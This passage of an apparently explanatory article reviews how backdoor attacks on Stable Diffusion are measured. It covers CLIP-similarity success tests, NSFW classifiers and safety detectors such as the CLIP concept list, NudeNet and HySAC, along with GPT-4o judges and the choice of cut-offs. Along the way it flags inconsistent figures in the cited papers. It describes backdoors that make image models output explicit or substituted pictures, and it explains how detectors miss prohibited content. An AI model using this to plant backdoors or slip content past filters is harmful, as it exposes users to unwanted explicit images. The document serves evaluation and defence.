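because no successful output can score above 1 and no failed output above c. Here the minimum is about 0.3%, and it would be that low only if the few successes were exact copies and all the failures scored exactly 0.7.

The simplest explanation is a misprint in the similarity, but the MSE of 0.388 is also unusual. Every other face model that had not learned this target had an MSE between 0.443 and 0.463 and a similarity below 0.60. The outputs may therefore have been different. Perhaps the unfamiliar trigger sometimes activated the backdoor for pornographic photographs, which would resemble the anime pictures more than an ordinary face does. In that case, the model would have returned prohibited content while its success rate for the stated target was zero. Confirming this would require the output images.

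The odd value also affects a comparison in the main table by raising the model's average similarity to 0.830, ahead of the equal-weight version's 0.795. If the value had been 0.583, as it was for the equal-weight version, the average would be 0.791 and the model would no longer lead.

The same inequality casts doubt on an inpainting result. For the anime target, the single network with three backdoors has an average similarity of 0.967 and a success rate of 89.9%. An average that high requires a success rate of at least 89.0%, so both figures can be right only if nearly every success was an exact copy and nearly every failure scored just below 0.7.

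### Adding a content classifier

In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) studied versions of Stable Diffusion that draw a picture from a text and a guide image, such as a map of edges. The attacker's target was an explicit picture. They counted a triggered output as a success only if a classifier gave it a probability above 0.7 of being NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning nudity or other explicit material) and its CLIP similarity to the reference picture was also above 0.7. These cut-offs aren't equivalent, because the first is a probability and the second is a cosine.

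Lapid and Dubin added the similarity condition so that returning just any explicit picture would not count as success. The table shows what the combined test would decide for four kinds of output if both parts work as intended.

| Triggered output | Explicit, by the classifier | Similar, by CLIP | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of an explicit target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A different explicit picture | Yes | No | No |
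| Near-copy of a harmless-looking target | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary picture | No | No | No |

The combined test is useful for checking whether a model learned one particular explicit target. It is a poor safety test because it misses other explicit images, which would matter about as much to a user who had asked for a landscape. It would also give a Fake Face backdoor a success rate of zero, however well the backdoor worked.

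Success rates ranged from 64% to 100% across two versions of Stable Diffusion, two image collections and three poison rates. Each rate appears to come from 100 test images, so 91% has a 95% Wilson interval of about 84% to 95%. Lapid and Dubin report only how often images met both conditions for success. At 64%, the failures could be explicit images unlike the target, or images similar to the target that the classifier did not label explicit. Separate rates for each condition would distinguish these cases.

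Two unlabeled columns, probably CLIP similarity, list averages of 0.60 to 0.74 for clean outputs, and four of the twelve exceed 0.7. The paper doesn't specify whether these outputs were compared with the attacker's picture or with the original photographs. If they were compared with the attacker's picture, the similarity condition excluded few ordinary images, and separating malicious images from ordinary ones depended mostly on the classifier. If they were compared with the original photographs, the values don't measure similarity to the target.

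Two results for faces drawn by the newer Stable Diffusion at a poison rate of 5% are also hard to reconcile. Triggered outputs average 0.61, with a success rate of 74%. The successes must have scored above 0.7, so the failures can have averaged at most about 0.37, allowing for rounding. That is lower than any average for unrelated pictures in *MixBridge*. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP, or the unlabelled columns may contain something other than the similarity used in the success test.

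### CLIP as a detector of prohibited content

A program can also use CLIP to check an image for prohibited content without a target picture. It compares the image with texts that describe unwanted concepts and flags the image if it is too close to any of them. Stable Diffusion's safety checker worked this way, with 17 concepts.

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with five other detectors on 1,000 images from a nudity collection and a mixed set of 442 images. In the mixed set, 205 images show nudity, violence or firearms, and 237 are safe. A miss is an unsafe image that the detector accepts, and a false alarm is a safe image that it flags.

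| Detector | Basis | Misses, nudity set | Misses, mixed set | False alarms, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP concept list | Similarity to 17 texts | 13.6% | 22.1% | 2.0% |
| CLIP-classifier | Classifier trained on CLIP embeddings | 2.7% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| NudeNet | Networks trained to detect nudity | 8.8% | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| NSFW-CNN | Inception-v3 trained on explicit images | 14.7% | 35.9% | 4.5% |
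| Q16 | CLIP tuned on moral judgements of images | 71.5% | 29.4% | 8.3% |
| HySAC | CLIP retrained to separate safe and unsafe content | 0.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |

The concept list and CLIP-classifier both use the large ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, but CLIP-classifier missed far fewer unsafe images and raised fewer false alarms. The embeddings therefore contain much of the information needed to identify unsafe images, but a fixed list of texts is a poor way to extract it.

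Detectors also differ in what they are designed to detect. NudeNet detects nudity, not guns, which partly explains why it missed more of the mixed set. Q16 covers a wider range of offensive content but missed most of the nudity. A claim that an image "passed the safety filter" therefore means little unless the reader knows which filter was used and which kinds of content are meant.

The false-alarm rates would probably be higher for photographs of people, because the 237 safe images include none. They don't measure how often a detector would flag a swimmer, a medical photograph or a painted nude. The nudity set doesn't measure this either. Each detector's accuracy and miss rate on that set add up to 100%, which suggests that it contained no safe images.

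The figures for the mixed set also contain errors. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean less than one false alarm in 237 images. With 11.0% misses and 0.1% false alarms, CLIP-classifier should have an accuracy of about 95%, but the paper lists 76.9%. For HySAC, the detector that Poppi and colleagues propose, the same calculation gives 88%, but the paper lists 78.9%. HySAC ranks first by the printed accuracies but well behind CLIP-classifier by the error rates. The large difference between CLIP-classifier and the concept list on the nudity set is more reliable, because those figures are consistent.

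HySAC places unsafe images further from the centre of its embedding space and flags any image beyond a certain distance. Its results also show how sensitive such a detector can be to that cut-off.

| HySAC cut-off | Misses, nudity set | Misses, mixed set | False alarms, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| 0.53 | 10.8% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| 0.54 | 40.4% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.55 | 40.4% | 38.4% | 2.0% |

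The main comparison combines the miss rate for the nudity set at a cut-off of 0.52 with the two error rates for the mixed set at 0.53, and no single cut-off gives all three rates. A cut-off of 0.52 catches almost all the nudity but raises false alarms on 43.7% of the safe images in the mixed set. At 0.55, HySAC has the same false-alarm rate as the CLIP concept list but misses 38.4% of the unsafe images, compared with 22.1% for the list.

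Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when prohibited images are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 generated images are prohibited. With the concept list's error rates on the mixed set, a monitor would catch 78 of them and flag about 2,000 harmless images, or roughly 26 false alarms for every correct one. In a laboratory test of a backdoor, where most triggered outputs may be explicit, misses are the larger concern because they lower the measured success rate.

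A researcher can correct a measured success rate for the detector's errors, as with the classifier in *BadSR*. With a miss rate of 13.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a measured rate of 80% means a true rate of about 92%. The correction works only if the detector's error rates are about the same on the backdoored model's outputs as on the test images. Blurry or distorted outputs could easily change those rates.

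### Classifiers, multimodal judges and people

CLIP image similarity remains useful when an attacker would accept variants of a picture, such as a shifted or cropped copy that a pixel test might reject. Such changes rarely affect how someone would describe the picture, so they should have little effect on its CLIP embedding. CLIP similarity needs only one example of the target and no new training, and it can score thousands of outputs quickly. However, a network trained to identify people would be more suitable for testing whether a new portrait shows the person in the Fake Face pictures, because CLIP is not a face-recognition system.

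A trained classifier, such as the one Guo and colleagues used for *BadSR*, can be more accurate than CLIP similarity for a single, well-defined target. However, each new target requires collecting examples and training a new classifier, and the classifier's accuracy may fall on outputs from a different image model.

*BackdoorDM*, by Lin and colleagues, proposes a more general method in which GPT-4o answers yes-or-no questions about each output. A new backdoor target then requires only a new question. The questions can also cover details that CLIP handles badly, such as which object has which colour.

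The choice of test affects which attack seems strongest. Lin and colleagues list success rates from GPT-4o and from an image classifier next to CLIP text scores, and the attacks rank differently by CLIP score than by success rate. The rankings can differ because a CLIP text score averages how well the images fit a text, while a success rate is the share of images that contain the target. The difference doesn't show which ranking is right.

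The benchmark's February 2025 version doesn't report how often GPT-4o agrees with people. The nearest evidence is Ren and colleagues' study of super-resolution, in which GPT-4o's ratings of hallucination agreed only moderately with people's. Deciding whether a picture contains a cat is much easier than rating subtle false details, so agreement should be higher. Newer models may also do better. Researchers still need to measure the model's error rates on the kind of picture they are studying, and count any refusals to assess explicit images separately.

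Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement when nearly all outputs succeed. Suppose a person and an automatic judge each call 95 of 100 outputs successful, and they agree on 92 of the 100. That sounds good, but two judges who gave those answers at random would agree on 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each judge found five failures, but they agreed on only one. A sample for checking a judge therefore needs many failures, including pictures close to the cut-off.

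Human reviewers can consider context if they see the user's request and know how the picture will be used. They need this information because a portrait of the wrong person looks harmless on its own. Reviewers will disagree about some cases, so at least two people should review each picture independently. Explicit material can distress reviewers, so researchers can use automatic tests for the clear cases and ask people to check the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest.

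People can also deliberately manipulate images to mislead automatic tests, so passing one does not prove that a picture is safe.

### Setting a cut-off

A cut-off of 0.7 has no special meaning for CLIP similarity. Researchers can derive one from their own images, using three groups:

- **Clean outputs** come from a clean model that receives the same triggered inputs. They show how similar unrelated pictures are to the target.
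- **Harmless look-alikes** resemble the target but should not count as matches. For one of the Fake Face portraits, they could be photographs of other people with a similar pose, hairstyle and background.
- **True matches** are copies of the target with changes that the researcher is willing to accept, such as slight blur, cropping or compression.

Suppose the similarities in each group follow a bell curve. The clean outputs have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the look-alikes 0.68 and 0.05, and the true matches 0.90 and 0.05. These numbers are invented except for 0.58, which is close to the clean face network's average.

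| Cut-off | Clean outputs accepted | Look-alikes accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4.0% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.1% | 34% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 8.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 84% |

A cut-off of 0.70 accepts only one in a thousand clean outputs, but it also accepts about a third of the look-alikes. The clean network's 0% success rate is therefore not enough to justify the cut-off. It shows that ordinary outputs rarely pass by accident, but not that every image above 0.70 is the attacker's picture.

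A cut-off of 0.80 would suit a researcher who wants to accept fewer than 1% of look-alikes. Someone screening for possible attacks might prefer 0.75 and check the accepted images by eye. Both should choose the cut-off on one set of images and measure its error rates on another, because it will look more accurate on the images used to choose it than on new ones.

The second set also has to be large enough, because even if none of 50 look-alikes passes, the Wilson interval for the false-match rate still extends to about 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 380 look-alikes with no false matches. The measurements have to be repeated for each new CLIP version, target or type of image, since any of these can change the similarities in all three groups.
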